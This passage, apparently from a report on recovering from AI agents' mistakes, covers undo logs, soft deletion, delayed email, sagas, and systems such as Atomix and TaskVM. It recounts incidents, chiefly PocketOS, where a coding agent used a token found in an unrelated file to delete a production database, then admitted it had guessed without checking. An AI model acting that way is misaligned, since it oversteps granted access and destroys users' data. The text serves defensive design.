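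The log shows less about what an agent relied on. Within a single step, it covered only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared material, because text fetched earlier stays in an agent's context and the agent can reuse it without another request. Over a whole session, the log covered 99.8% of the material that agents reported using, but they often reported material they had not used. A model judge put the share at 32%, and a human judge at 49%. Khan concludes that the log's true coverage was below 70%.

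Logs can also include reads that later actions didn't depend on. Lyu and colleagues note that agents read very broadly, for example searching an entire codebase to find one function. If every read counts as a dependence, reversing a change to one customer's record could cast doubt on everything an agent did after scanning the customer table.

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the agent's program record reads and also the identifiers of the memories and results that each claim, plan and tool call cites. When someone identifies a faulty memory, the system follows these links forward to everything that depended on it. It keeps any step that has other support, and reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

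They tested this with GPT-4o on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks with planted faults:

| Repair method | Correct answer after repair | Share of those in which the error returned | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow recorded links, rerun only what the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Let a model judge what needs repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Follow recorded links, rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

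The researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory to check whether the error returned. Following the links gave more correct answers with fewer model calls, but over a quarter of the repairs did not last. Rerunning nearly everything made repairs much more likely to last, at about four times the cost.

The tests provide less evidence about tracing than these percentages suggest. The system checked 143 memories that the agent had derived from other material and that might have been affected. It judged that 141 had independent support, and it removed none of the 143. Most of the measured repair therefore came from deleting memories already known to be faulty and redoing the steps that had produced them. The support check was also easy to pass. If a plan fixed both a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination was enough to keep the whole plan. Wang and colleagues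 also told the system at the start which memories were faulty, whereas the company would first have to discover its wrong merge.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) applies similar reasoning to plans. For example, a user might mention a Friday afternoon flight that contradicts something in the assistant's memory. If the assistant corrects only that memory, it may still confirm a meeting that depended on the old one. The proposed system withdraws a plan when an essential premise fails and nothing else supports the plan. It marks plans as uncertain when their link to the failed premise is weaker.

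Such records are scarce in practice. According to *Always-On Agents*, the great majority of systems offer no definite list of decisions to repair when an agent has acted on a record that later turns out to be bad. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests combining the dependencies an agent declares with the reads a program observes, and checking more widely when the effects are uncertain. That seems sensible, since agents may declare the wrong dependencies, and logs may omit or overstate what matters.

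### Who chooses the action and who judges a conflict

People who notice a problem usually know what looks wrong but not which action caused it. DistEdit therefore lets a person select a region of text and undo only the changes made there. It also labels each action with its author, because Prakash and Knister found that undoing the latest action by anyone often confused people. A program could apply the same idea to an agent's work by treating each customer's record as a region. An employee would open the daughter's record and see every change to it, labeled with the agent and task responsible.

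A person's choice of which command to undo should stay fixed even if a colleague runs more commands first, so Choudhary and Dewan's system lets the person mark that command. The system undoes the marked command and all later ones, then redoes only the later ones, but it does not detect conflicts.

Rules suit conflicts that a program can define in advance. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that proposes meeting times from an outdated calendar, and a second step that then sends the invitations. Redoing only the first step could leave guests invited to a time that is no longer among the proposed times. DART blocks a partial rollback if a completed later step has used the output of the step being redone, and reruns the whole task instead.

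DART handled all tests of this kind correctly. However, people must first write and review a description of what each step uses and produces. DART also responds only to visible failures such as an error or a timeout, and the wrong merge caused neither. Rerunning the task would not recall the invitations either.

A language model can judge whether a change affects its work, which is harder to write as a rule. In CoAgent, when one agent changes something that another has read, the second agent receives a notice and makes this judgement. If the change does affect its work, the agent repairs only the steps that relied on the old value. CoAgent itself reverses any writes that happened in the wrong order, using inverses registered in advance.

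On ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast. Agents with no coordination passed 13% of trials. With a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, in 5% of trials an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered. That is encouraging, but these agents were still running and had their reasoning in context, whereas an agent asked about a merge days later may have only a log.

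People are best at judging later work that they did themselves. They are also slow, so it makes sense to ask them only about cases that a rule has deferred or an agent has marked as uncertain.

### Undoing the table update

Suppose the agent changed three cells in the daughter's row of the shared table. It replaced her name and phone number with her father's, and changed her account from "private" to "trade". The company saved the old values and now runs a conditional reversal on each cell:

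| Cell | What the sales staff did since | Result of the reversal | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Nothing | Her name returns | Nothing |
| Phone number | Rang her father, who gave a new number, and entered it | The new number stays | It is her father's number |
| Account type | Read "trade" and quoted her a trade price | "Private" returns | The quote has the wrong price |

The name is the simple case. Reversing the account type succeeds and reports no conflict, because the salesperson only read that cell. If the sales program logs who opens each record, the company can ask the few people who opened her record in those days whether they relied on the account type. The log would help less with an agent that reads the entire table every night for a sales report, since it would show that the agent had read every row.

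The phone number is the hardest of the three. The reversal protects later work, but here the later work resulted from the agent's mistake. The salesperson entered the father's new number in good faith because the row had his name on it. If the daughter had given a new number of her own, the history would look the same, and keeping the new number would be right. Comparing old and new values can't distinguish these cases, but the salesperson who made the call probably remembers who answered.

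DistEdit reverses as much of a group of changes as it can when some of them conflict. Here that would leave the daughter's name beside her father's number, and the next call about her account would go to him. The company should therefore mark the row as unresolved, show the salesperson the old, changed and current values, and block use of the number until the salesperson replies.

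## Deleting without destroying: trash bins and soft deletion

The company could separate the daughter's and father's records more easily if it could see how each looked last year. The old exports would show this, but the agent deleted the whole folder in its second tool call. Nobody has edited the exports since, so restoring the folder would fully reverse the deletion. Whether anyone can restore it depends on the type of deletion, because some deletions destroy data at once and others only hide it for a time.

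### How a trash bin works

A desktop trash bin splits deletion into two actions, and only the second destroys anything. On a typical Linux desktop, it works like this:

1. A person deletes a file. The desktop program moves the file to a trash folder without changing its contents.
2. The program saves a small note with the file's original location and the time of deletion.
3. If the person chooses to restore the file, the program reads the note and moves the file back.
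4. If the person empties the bin, the program deletes the file and the note, and the computer can reuse the space.

Moving a file within one disk changes only the record of its location, so a two-hour film goes into the bin about as quickly as a letter.

The trash bin is part of a style of interface that imitates an office. The Xerox Star, released in 1981, showed documents, folders and in-baskets as small pictures on a desktop. Apple's Lisa had a similar desktop with a wastebasket in 1983, and the Macintosh followed with its Trash in 1984. Early Macintoshes emptied the Trash automatically, for example at shutdown. From 1991, files stayed in the Trash until the user emptied it.

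### Deletion marks and retention windows

Databases can do much the same without moving anything. In soft deletion, each row has an extra field, often called "deleted at", that is normally empty. To delete customer 52, the program writes the current time in that field. Ordinary queries return only rows where the field is empty, so the customer disappears from every screen. Clearing the field brings the customer back. A separate job, perhaps run every night, does the purge, permanently removing rows that were soft-deleted longer ago than the retention window allows.

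With soft deletion, every query has to filter out records marked as deleted. Programmers can build this filter into their software once, but an agent that writes its own database queries may leave it out, and could then email customers whose records the company deleted last week.

Cloud services apply the same design to whole projects and to volumes, which are virtual disks. Their retention windows vary widely. NetApp, which makes storage systems, keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default. The hosting company Railway allows 48 hours, and the analytics company Qlik allows 14 days for deleted apps. Neo4j's *Delete and restore projects* and Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describe 30-day windows. AWS lets customers choose the period, as its *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin* explains.

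### What it costs to keep deleted things

Soft-deleted data takes up as much space as before, so the recovery period can be shorter than promised. According to Dell's *EqualLogic Group Manager Administrator's Guide*, the storage system normally keeps deleted volumes for a week but starts purging them early if free space runs low. An agent that writes a lot of new data could therefore shorten the time left to recover what it deleted.

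Deleted items can also cause name conflicts. In *Cannot restore my volume*, injung describes deleting a Railway volume called "cache-volume" and trying to create a new one with the same name. Railway refused because the hidden volume still had the name. Restoring a file can also cause a conflict if someone has since created a new one at its old path. The program then has to rename one of the files or overwrite it.

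A restored record may no longer be consistent with other records. If a program restores a customer but not the customer's orders, the account looks as if it had never been used. Roboflow, whose customers train image-recognition models, cancels any training in progress when someone deletes a project, and restoring the project presumably doesn't resume the training.

Privacy law limits the use of soft deletion. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company must normally respond within a month. Hiding a record does not erase it, so after a valid request the company has to purge the data, including any copies in old exports, without waiting for a long recovery window to run out. It also has to stop the data from returning when somebody restores an older copy.

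### A fixed amount of time to notice

Soft deletion suits agents because it works even when the agent doesn't know it is making a mistake. A trash bin keeps whatever is deleted, regardless of the reason, while a command object can reverse an action only if someone has worked out what the action will overwrite and saved it.

It also turns the time allowed for noticing into a number. If *d* is the time until someone notices, *r* is the time needed to restore the data and *w* is the retention window, the data is recoverable when

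d + r < w

Suppose the agent deleted the exports at 10:00 on 1 September, and the daughter wrote ten days later:

| | 48-hour window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Purge | 3 September, 10:00 | 1 October, 10:00 |
| Daughter writes | 11 September, 10:00 | 11 September, 10:00 |
| Result | The exports have been gone for eight days | The company has 20 days left to restore them |

The time needed to restore a deleted item matters more when the recovery window is short. If an agent deletes something at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 18:00 on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Even 30 days would be too short for some errors, such as the false police tip described earlier, which went undetected for two months.

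### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it kept its live database on a Railway volume. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account of what happened in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It found that some login credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume. This required a token, a kind of password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

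The agent then sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the event may not give the true cause.

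The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume, and the newest one left was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of those customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing some of the newest firms, even though they had no account in the restored database.

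Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. Crane then wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Cooper also said it took 30 minutes, counted from when they made contact. But in his first post, Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes, and he quoted a reply. He added that more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. It is unclear why Railway did not restore the data sooner.

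Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. These backups saved PocketOS, but the customer could not see them or restore them without Railway's help.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit tokens to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Such a limit might have kept the agent away from the live database, but it would not have let the agent change domains while stopping it from deleting volumes in the same place.

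They agree that anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted volumes immediately. Crane noticed the loss almost at once, so a 48-hour window would have left nearly two days to reverse it.

### A safeguard for people who click

Railway added its waiting period for deleted projects with human mistakes in mind. When the company introduced it, it described customers who had panicked after deleting the wrong project (Railway, 2025).

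Railway also knew that the API worked differently. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after using the API to delete the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard", but did not offer to restore anything from a disaster backup. PocketOS may have fared better partly because Crane's post drew millions of views.

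Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would now also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also began to delay deleting a volume's backups.

Abdelwahab described the new rule as covering all deletions. Railway's replies on its customer forum suggest that it was narrower. Answering sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a staff member said that Railway had updated the specific API request that deletes a volume. Other requests could still behave differently:

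| What the customer did | Time available to undo it |
|---|---|
| Deleted a project or volume in the dashboard | 48 hours |
| Deleted a volume through the API | None until April 2026, then 48 hours |
| Deleted a project from the command line | None, according to a support reply in June 2026 |
| Wiped a volume without deleting it | Apparently none, according to a reply in May 2026 |

The June reply went to whoszsubham (2026), who explained in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* that a clean-up of empty projects had also removed a live one. The project held data for active online shops and had no backups. Support replied that deletions from the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, though the storage team would check whether anything was left. Either the April change did not cover whole projects or the support team was following the old rule. Either way, a customer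 who had read that all deletions were now reversible could have been badly misled.

The last row of the table matters for agents too. Soft deletion usually protects only what a program formally deletes. If an agent replaces a file's contents with a blank page, nothing goes into the bin. Replying to muckenhammer-create in *Production Data Loss* (2026), Railway distinguished deleting a volume from wiping it, which empties the volume but keeps it in place. Backups are the usual safeguard, but according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes all its backups.

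Railway does offer a more independent copy for some databases. Its *Point-in-Time Recovery* continuously sends a record of the database's changes to separate storage, so a customer can restore the database to any moment in the period covered. This protects against overwriting as well as deletion. An agent's token should not be able to delete that storage, or the agent could destroy both copies.

### Three more losses

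In the Antigravity incident of late 2025, described in the first section, the agent's command skipped the recycle bin. If the user had deleted the same files in an ordinary desktop window, Windows would normally have put them in the bin.

It is less certain that an agent caused the loss of a Swedish television series. In October 2026, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere") (Örn, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 later investigated, blamed human error and said no AI was involved.

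TV4's programme director also said that a backup had failed. A working backup would have protected the season no matter who deleted it. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, but the lost version had taken hundreds of days of editing, and the premiere moved from November to 2027.

William Baude, the law professor who had asked Claude for new page numbers, was luckier. He discovered the loss after coming back from lunch. Dropbox, which stores copies of users' files on its servers, had kept earlier versions, and he restored everything from those, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

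Nobody has disclosed which version of Claude was involved or how it had access to the files, so it is unclear whether the deletions bypassed the computer's trash bin. Evidently nothing limited the agent to the notes it was supposed to renumber. The surviving copy was on a service that Claude did not control. A service that only mirrored the folder would not have helped, because it would have copied the deletions too.

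### Making soft deletion work for agents

For an agent, a trash bin is useful only if every deletion goes through it. Replacing an agent's delete tool with one that moves files to the trash is a good start, but an agent with terminal access can still delete a folder with many other commands or with a short program it writes itself. It is safer to build the protection into the storage, so that the disk or file service keeps old versions no matter which program deletes a file. The agent then doesn't have to choose the safe command.

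The right to purge should be separate from the right to delete. Otherwise an agent can delete a folder and then empty the trash. An agent asked to free up disk space might reasonably empty it, because the trash is full of large files that nobody seems to be using. Roboflow lets customers control who can put things in the trash and who can restore them, but it also lets someone empty the trash immediately. At Railway, a forced deletion leaves nothing to recover, according to the reply to pig113-collab in *Database lost*.

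The right to restore is less dangerous, but an agent may not be able to use it correctly. In July 2026, a Railway customer accidentally deleted a test database and tried to restore it from the command line (*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, 2026). The attach command reported success, and the volume appeared in a list with its purge date, but its files stayed inaccessible. Railway explained that a deleted volume is frozen and that administrators must use the restoration link sent to them by email. The customer had already lost the data. An agent that trusted the success message might have reported that the data was restored, and the restoration period could have ended before anyone checked.

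That email also notifies users of the deletion. Without it, an agent's user may not know there is anything to restore before the retention window ends. In April 2026, thwu1 reported in *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover* (2026) that Claude Code had deleted a project on Railway about half an hour earlier. Others on the forum suggested looking for the restoration email, but thwu1 had not received one. The discussion ended without a recovery.

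Qlik's system can also notify other programs when someone deletes an app. The event it publishes shows whether the deletion is recoverable and, if so, the date after which the app may be purged. A company could use these events to send a daily summary to whoever is responsible for the data. If an agent removed 300 temporary files and each deletion triggered its own message, people would probably soon stop reading them.

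The company in the example could store its exports on a service that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and not allow the agent to purge them. After the clean-up, the office manager would get a note that a folder of exports from earlier years would be permanently deleted on 1 October. The manager might see no reason to keep it and do nothing. But when the daughter wrote on 11 September, the folder would still be recoverable, and last year's export would show her and her father as two separate customers.

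## Effects that leave the system: delayed sending and compensation

With the right saved copies, the company can reverse most of what the agent did to the company's data. But the fourth tool call sent emails to customers, and restoring a copy can't undo that. An email that someone has read is an external effect, which is a consequence outside the system the company can restore. A payment that has reached a supplier and a false tip that has reached the police are also external effects.

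Programmers met this problem long before agents. Archer, Conway and Schneider, whose script model described executed and pending commands, pointed out in 1984 that information, once communicated, cannot be "uncommunicated". Someone who prints a letter can undo the edits that led to it, but the printed page stays as it is. They considered three responses:

1. The user decides when earlier commands become final.
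2. The system makes them final by itself, whenever a command affects something outside.
3. The system holds back the outside effect while the user can still undo the command that caused it.

They found none of these satisfactory in every case, as the letter illustrates. If users have to declare their work final, they have one more thing to remember and may do it before they notice a mistake. If the system decides, printing one page can make a morning's editing permanent. If the system holds the page back, the user can't proofread it on paper, which may be why they printed it. Later designs mostly delay effects, compensate for them afterwards, or do both.

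### Rewinding an email server

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe an undo system for people who run email servers. Suppose an administrator installs a faulty spam filter at 9:00 and notices at 13:00 that it has been discarding customers' orders. Restoring the morning's backup would repair the server but lose four hours of mail. Their system takes three steps instead:

1. Rewind: the whole server, including its operating system, returns to a snapshot from before 9:00.
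2. Repair: the administrator fixes the filter, and can change anything else.
3. Replay: the system delivers the morning's mail again through the repaired filter, then repeats what users did in their mailboxes, in the original order where order matters.

Replay is possible because a separate program in front of the server records each request before the server handles it. The record describes what the user wanted, such as "delete the message with this ID", rather than which parts of the disk changed, so the repaired server, or even a different one, can carry out the same request correctly. Ordinary email software renumbers messages when a folder changes, so Brown and Patterson also gave every message a permanent ID.

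The prototype slowed the server only a little, and one disk could hold days or weeks of the log.

Replay causes a problem when users have already seen the old state. Suppose the repair is a stricter virus filter, and somebody read an infected message at 10:00. After the replay, that message has disappeared. There are four ways to deal with such differences:

| Remedy | Example with email | Limit |
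|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the difference | Messages appear in a new order | People notice if a message they have read disappears |
| Explain it | A new message apologises and gives the reason | The reader may already have acted on the old message |
| Widen the boundary | A second server that received the data rewinds too | Nobody can rewind a person, and the second server may have passed the data on |
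| Delay the effect | The server waits before giving a sender the final notice that delivery has failed | Some messages cannot wait |

Brown and Patterson's system uses the last remedy for bounces, the notices that mail servers send when they cannot deliver a message. The server immediately notifies the sender that delivery failed and that it will keep trying, then typically waits four hours before sending the final bounce. If the administrator repairs the server in time, the message arrives late but otherwise normally. Once the final bounce has gone out, the system does not deliver the message during replay, because the sender may already have reacted in some other way, such as by telephoning.

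The system also cancels a user's deletion of a message if the replay changes the message's content, because the original reason for deleting it may no longer hold. It then tells the user. This can leave some unwanted messages in the mailbox, but it avoids destroying one that the user would now want.

Brown and Patterson expected users to accept these differences if the system explained them well, since people already accepted filters that replaced infected messages with a notice. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later evaluated the tool with human participants by measuring the service's dependability. They found benefits, but also behaviour that needed improvement. These measurements don't show whether mailbox owners are content with an apology in place of a message.

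### Undo send

Gmail's "undo send" is a well-known example of delayed sending. As O'Reilly's *Temporary Undo* explains, when someone presses send, the program keeps the message for a few seconds and shows an undo button. If they press undo, the program doesn't send the message, and nothing has to be reversed because the message has not left yet. The designer Clayton Miller calls this "delayed passive confirmation", since doing nothing counts as agreement.

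The undo window, during which the sender can still cancel, lasts at most 30 seconds in Gmail. That is long enough to catch a common kind of error. Gmail's product manager, Keith Coleman, told Slate that people's mistakes "were being discovered right after send", when they saw the wrong name in the "To" field and rushed to close the browser window.

Delayed sending therefore helps only if the sender looks at the message again within seconds and can see the error in it. It works well for slips, such as choosing the wrong Anna from a list of contacts. It helps much less with a mistaken plan, because someone who has confused two customers can reread the email and still think it is right.

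An agent may not look again. It can send 40 emails in a few seconds and move on to the next task, and every undo window will have closed before the person who delegated the work opens the log. A second model could check each email during the delay, since 30 seconds is long enough to read it and compare it with the customer's record. It might catch a missing attachment or an address that doesn't match. But it would probably approve the email to the daughter, because after the wrong merge her record also contained her father's name.

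### Drafts and review queues

The obvious change for an agent is to make the window longer. In the blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes placing a program between the agent and every service it uses. Harmless actions such as reading a file would go through at once. Emails would become drafts, calendar events would be tentative, and chat messages would wait in a queue until a person or another AI system had reviewed them.

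In one of miclchen's examples, a recruiting agent drafts eight replies to candidates, proposes three interviews, changes the status of five applications and writes one message to a manager. By miclchen's rough guess, a reviewer would take three to five minutes to check this batch of 17 actions, which covers about an hour of the agent's work. That is 11 to 18 seconds per action, enough to spot a confidential salary in a calendar invitation but not to investigate whether two candidates are the same person.

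If nobody pays attention, an email with an undo window goes out when the window ends, while a draft stays unsent, perhaps for weeks. An inattentive reviewer therefore causes wrong emails with an undo window and missing emails with drafts. If the email warns a customer about a cancelled delivery, not sending it could easily be worse.

Delay is also a bigger drawback here than with soft deletion. A trash bin can keep a folder for 30 days because the folder disappears from view immediately and only its destruction is delayed. Delaying an email also delays its useful effect, so few companies would hold all their correspondence for 30 days to catch a few bad messages.

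An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. If its email tool reports success while the message waits in a queue, the agent may send a follow-up that refers to an email nobody has received. As miclchen notes, developers can tell the agent that the message is pending, which gives it more to keep track of, or let it continue as if the message had been sent and sort out the differences later. The second option looks riskier, because a reviewer who rejects one email may also have to reject everything the agent did assuming it had been sent.

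### Compensation and sagas

Some effects have to happen before anyone can check the whole task. For example, a traveller can't wait until the whole trip is certain to reserve the flight, because the seats may sell out. The remaining option is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it.

Garcia-Molina and Salem systematized this idea in 1987 for long database tasks. If a database treats such a task as one transaction, it may keep other users waiting for the data until the task ends. They proposed splitting the task into a series of short transactions, called a saga. Each transaction becomes final as soon as it finishes, and each has a matching transaction that compensates for it if a later step fails.

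Suppose an agent books a trip. It reserves a flight and a hotel, then fails to find a rental car, and the traveller doesn't want to go without one. The system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

| Step | Result | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | Reserved | Cancel the reservation, second | A cancelled reservation in the airline's records |
| 2. Hotel | Reserved | Cancel the room, first | A $30 cancellation fee |
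| 3. Car | Failed | None needed | Nothing |

The order of cancellations matters, as in linear undo. For example, the hotel might offer a discount to passengers on that flight and charge the full price if the agent cancels the flight first.

At the end the traveller has no bookings, as before, but has lost $30. Someone else may also have wanted the last room during those few minutes, found the hotel full and gone elsewhere. The system can't compensate that person, because it has no record of them. The cancellation can also fail, for instance if the hotel's website is down, and then somebody has to complete it later.

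*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents in everyday use, adopts the saga model and requires every instruction with side effects to include an explicit compensation. The paper acknowledges that "an email sent cannot be unsent" and that this requirement is the part of its design furthest beyond what current software can do. For example, if several agents have worked on the same data, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

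SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to plans that several language-model agents carry out together. It keeps a lasting record of the steps, uses separate agents to validate them, and runs the compensations automatically when a step fails. miclchen points out that, in exchange for this flexibility, SagaLLM does not guarantee the same result as running the agents one at a time. *Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that SagaLLM also assumes that someone has provided a compensation for each step and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state. Those assumptions fail for irreversible effects.

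The survey found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. These cover three different abilities: restoring an agent's internal state, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect that has already happened outside the system. According to the survey, the third is even rarer. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost, or how much overhead it adds. Database engineers have measured such things for decades, and Brown and Patterson reported their prototype's overhead in 2003. The test results for the next two systems, Atomix and TaskVM, are therefore useful even though some of the tests were small.

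### Atomix: hold back what cannot be reversed

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine delay with compensation. Their system sits between an agent and its tools and treats each call according to what could be done about it later:

- It runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. A hotel reservation belongs here, even though cancelling may cost a fee.
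- It holds back actions that can easily wait, such as changes to a local file, and applies them when the task succeeds.
- It also holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, and tells the agent that they are queued.

In the Atomix travel example, the agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then asks to send a confirmation email. The reservations happen immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations from the providers, but Atomix holds the email. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the group of actions to further additions. It sends the email once no earlier work by another agent can still affect the same bookings. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order and discards the email, so the traveller doesn't receive a false confirmation.

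Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a real mail connection. They created 500 cases in which a task ended badly and its email should not have gone out. The five causes included a failed tool, a timeout and outdated information.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
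| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

Atomix also sent all 500 valid emails in a matching set of cases, so it did not succeed just by blocking everything. Two other methods that hold messages back also let no wrong email through, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The advantage was smaller when the aim was only to recover from technical faults. In one test, GPT-4.1 handled simulated requests to an online shop, and each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong. Sometimes the tool made the change but lost its connection before reporting it. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind and restoring checkpoints completed 16, effectively a tie. Every other method, including saga-style compensation, completed 7% or less. When four simulated agents competed for the same orders and also had to send confirmations, at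 the same fault rate, 65% of runs with Atomix were free of errors, against 25% with checkpoints. Real tools fail far less often, so these percentages are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting results in an office.

The last row of the table of emails shows how much Atomix depends on correct labels. Atomix also doesn't check whether an email's content is true. If every tool works but the agent writes to the daughter under her father's name, Atomix treats the task as successful and the email goes out. Developers can add their own check just before an email is sent, but they have to know what to check for.

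Atomix also can't send several emails as a single unit. If it releases 40 and the twelfth keeps failing, it has already sent the first 11. It then stops and reports which emails it has and has not sent.

### TaskVM: show what a rollback cannot restore

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. Unlike Atomix, which does most of its work out of the user's sight, TaskVM shows users the limits of recovery. It labels each action reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When a user asks for a rollback, a preview lists the steps that TaskVM will restore and marks the effects for which it has no automatic remedy. TaskVM then uses its record of completed actions to carry out the rollback, for example by clearing a form or sending a cancellation notice.

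Yang and colleagues label effects differently from Atomix. They count a mistaken notification as compensatable because a second message can correct it, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues count an email as irreversible because nothing can withdraw it. Both are right about the facts, but the labels lead to different decisions. A system that treats the email as compensatable may send it at once and rely on a correction. That may be acceptable if the email gives the wrong meeting time, but if it reveals one customer's details to another, a correction cannot undo the disclosure.

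In Yang and colleagues' automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six attempts. Two comparison agents restored it in none of eight, because they had no command for it. TaskVM failed only one of a further 18 harder tests, also a rollback. Restoring an earlier state by clicking through other people's programs is evidently difficult, even with a small set of simulated applications.

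Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to compare TaskVM with an agent they could only talk to in a chat window. Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat agent. Eleven of them used rollback with TaskVM, 17 times in total, and 13 of those uses were in tasks that did not call for it. Two people used rollback with the chat agent, four times in total.

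Participants watched replays of recorded runs, so the agent behaved the same way in both groups of sessions. The ratings therefore show that people felt more in control, not that they recovered more. It is less clear whether they understood the situation better. Their confidence was about 70% with either interface. They answered every question about the state of the task correctly in 12 of 21 checks with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat, but there were too few checks to establish a difference.

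### The email to the customers

Suppose the company's agent wrote 40 emails, one for each merged record. A 30-second undo window would have made no difference, since the daughter complained ten days later. Holding the emails until the other three calls had finished, as Atomix does, would have helped if the table update had failed, but it succeeded. Keeping the emails in a drafts folder for a day would have given the office manager a chance to notice and question the father's name on an email to the daughter's address.

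A much longer delay could have made things worse, because the email revealed the mistake. If the company had held it for a month, the sales staff would have kept using the merged record, and the old exports would have been purged before anyone knew they were needed. It makes sense to hold an email only as long as someone or something is going to check it.

After that, the company can limit the damage by sending a few emails first. If four of the 40 merges are wrong, a random batch of ten has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. It could then wait a few days for complaints before sending the other 30. Some customers won't read the email or won't bother to reply, so silence after the first batch is only weak evidence that the rest are right.

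The agent could do better still by writing to the customers before the merge. It could ask each one to confirm their own name and phone number, without showing any details from the other record, and merge only after a reply. If its guess is wrong, the customer loses a minute and the data stays unchanged.

Delaying an agent's emails holds up its work when later steps need the reply. If each email waits four hours in a queue and customers take two hours to answer, a task with three exchanges takes 18 hours instead of six. A message can also go out of date while it waits, for example if the customer calls with a new number.

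A system like Atomix releases an email only when the whole group of actions is complete, so a group that contains both an email to a customer and a step that needs the customer's reply can never finish. The developer has to end the first group with the email and start a second one when the reply arrives. If something in the second group fails, the email from the first will already have been sent.

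The company can limit the delay by pausing only the work that depends on a reply. The 40 proposed merges involve 80 of the 10,000 entries, so the agent can tidy the other 9,920 in the meantime. The company might also send routine questions immediately and queue only emails that state something about a customer or promise a price, perhaps having a person approve them first.

The company can only compensate for the emails that have already gone. It can apologise to the daughter and confirm that her record is separate again. It should probably tell her father too, since his details went to someone else. The salesperson who quoted her a trade price has to honour it or withdraw it, and both options have drawbacks. Having the agent send a correction to all 40 customers would be a mistake, because most of the merges were right and a second email would make people doubt accurate records. To write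 only to those affected, the company needs a copy of every message and a list of its recipients, which the agent's program should have saved when it sent them.

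## Asking first: confirmation dialogs and approval prompts

If somebody had stopped the email before it went out, the company would not owe the daughter an apology. Many programs try to prevent such errors by asking first. A confirmation dialog is a small window that appears after a person gives a command and before the program carries it out. An approval prompt is the equivalent for agents. The agent's program pauses before a tool call and asks a person to allow it. Both work only if the person reads the question and can tell which answer is right.

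### The case for undo instead of a warning

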